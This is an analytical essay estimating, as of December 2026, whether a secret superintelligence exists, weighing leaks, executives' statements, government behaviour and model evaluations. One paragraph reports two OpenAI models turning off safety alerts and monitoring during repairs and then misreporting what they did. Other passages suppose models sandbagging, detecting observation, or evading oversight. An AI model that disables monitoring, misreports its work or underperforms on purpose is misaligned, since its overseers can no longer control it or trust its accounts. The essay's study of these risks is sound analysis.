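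The companies' leaders talk about superintelligence as something they have yet to build. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote on 30 November that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than lose human control of the future. The same month, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI was passing human abilities "in domain after domain". But he also called for speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, which would make little sense if he thought it had already happened.

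Leaked private statements are more useful evidence than public ones, which are easy to make. In October, Altman described three possible endgames to OpenAI's staff, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026), a Chinese account of that report, lists them as international regulation modelled on nuclear inspections, a merger of the leading developers, and one company getting far enough ahead to stop the rest. He favoured regulation and opposed the last option, but said OpenAI must not fall behind in the meantime. Somebody who secretly had a superintelligence would have little reason to worry about falling behind Anthropic. However, Altman must have known that his remarks might leak, and they did within about a week.

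The most frightened employees provide even better evidence. Some of Mills's sources wanted to stop training new models, and they would have had an overwhelming argument if they could have said that a superintelligence already existed. Instead, one researcher warned about what would happen "if we continue trying to make models much smarter", and Mills wrote that internal models hadn't reached that level. People this willing to talk would probably not all stay silent about an existing superintelligence, unless very few of them knew about it.

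The companies also behave as if they needed money and feared their rivals. Anthropic recently sold shares to the public, which subjected it to stricter rules against misleading investors. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling a six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. All this could be a cover story, but one company would have to make sacrifices to maintain it, and it would be remarkable if its closest competitors failed to notice.

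### Could a government have one?

There is less evidence about governments, and a lack of visible signs is a weaker reason to think that no secret project exists. States are better than companies at preventing leaks, and cyberweapons are most useful when nobody has seen them. The Soviet biological programme shows that even a very large staff doesn't guarantee early exposure. For a well-run state project, a 60 percent chance of staying hidden seems more realistic than 10 percent.

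The main reason to doubt that a government has secretly built superintelligence is that it would first have had to overtake the AI companies, which employ most of the leading researchers and own most of the chips. If the American government had instead taken over a company's system, people at that company would know, and the project would have the same problem with leaks as the company.

The US government did not seem to act in 2026 as if it had a superintelligence. AI companies had to tell the NSA how quickly their models were advancing on the mathematics of encryption. An agency with a better system should have known already, and could have moved sensitive networks to safer encryption without issuing an urgent public notice in December. The NSA might have feigned surprise to protect its secret, but that would have meant leaving American networks exposed for months.

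The public evidence about China is weaker. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, but he can judge only the models he knows about. In 2025, news outlets reported that DeepSeek had taken some employees' passports. This suggests that its owners or the government considered the employees' knowledge valuable, just as the missing papers Flyorov noticed suggested that fission research was valuable, but it doesn't show what they had built. China's continued demand for smuggled chips also suggests that its developers still feel short of compute, although more chips would be useful to a superintelligence too.

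### Could one exist without anybody knowing?

A superintelligence could already exist without a conspiracy to hide it, so the absence of leaks is not evidence against it. It could go unrecognized because it is hard to test models that can detect when people are watching and whose abilities depend on how people use them. Peter Wildeford, in a post quoted by Mowshowitz, says that AI companies use their models with roughly 10,000 times more compute than the public does. They can therefore get results that nobody would expect from the same model in ordinary use.

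Developers have already been unsure whether their models have particular dangerous abilities. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out "critical" hacking abilities, the highest level on its scale, in one of its models. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026), an article for the campaign group ControlAI, adds that OpenAI had reportedly just dismantled the team responsible for such judgements.

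In October, two OpenAI models helping to repair the company's systems wrongly switched off safety alerts and monitoring, then gave inaccurate accounts of what they had done, according to Huxiu. OpenAI had no satisfactory explanation at the time. A superintelligence might well interfere with monitoring to escape oversight, but it would be less likely to get caught than a careless model, which might do the same thing to finish a repair.

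Current models also appear to fall well short of the strict definition. They still propose biology experiments that specialists consider unworkable and design tests that METR's staff find useless. If they were superintelligent, they would have to be failing on purpose, in many fields and across thousands of copies, and nobody has found a frontier model doing anything close to that.

Existing models, run in large numbers on enough chips, can probably do some things that no human can and that nobody has yet asked them to do. This is much more likely than the existence of a secret superintelligence. The Navier–Stokes result was one surprise of this kind, and the next could be in hacking or weapons design.

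### Reasons to worry more, and less

One reason to think this is too reassuring is that METR's evidence ends in October, and the public usually learns about a new ability some months after the developer does. Research is also speeding up. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's projection that Claude will lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027. In November, *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported experts' views that superintelligence could arrive as soon as 2027.

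Suppose there were a 30 percent chance that somebody would build one in the next 12 months, with every month equally likely, and that outsiders would find out four months later. By the second half of that year, the chance that one existed undisclosed would be

30 percent × 4/12 = 10 percent,

before allowing for anything suspicious that people might notice in the meantime. The reassuring statements of late 2026 could all be true and still be out of date by spring.

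Outsiders also depend heavily on evidence that companies choose to release. Congress could reduce that dependence by subpoenaing Anthropic, a suggestion from the journalist Kelsey Piper that Mowshowitz supports. A subpoena could give legislators METR's full report and the material behind it. Until somebody with legal powers sees that kind of evidence at every leading developer, a determined company could hide a superintelligence.

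The best reason to worry less about a secret superintelligence is that many people would have to be wrong or lying at once for one to exist. Several companies with similar chips and ideas are competing closely, and researchers move between them. The executives who want to build superintelligence and the employees who want to stop them both say it hasn't been built yet. The outsiders with the best access found a doubling of speed, but an intelligence explosion should have produced a more dramatic change. These sources aren't fully independent, since most know only what the companies let them see, but they have very different motives.

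A reasonable estimate for early December 2026 is a less than 1 percent chance that a company's leaders are hiding a superintelligence, about a 1 percent chance that a state has one, and a 1 or 2 percent chance that one exists unrecognised. These figures are judgements, and the last depends partly on how strictly one applies the definition of superintelligence. They will also soon be out of date. If AI research keeps accelerating, an outsider who hears nothing new for six months should by then be less confident that no secret superintelligence exists.
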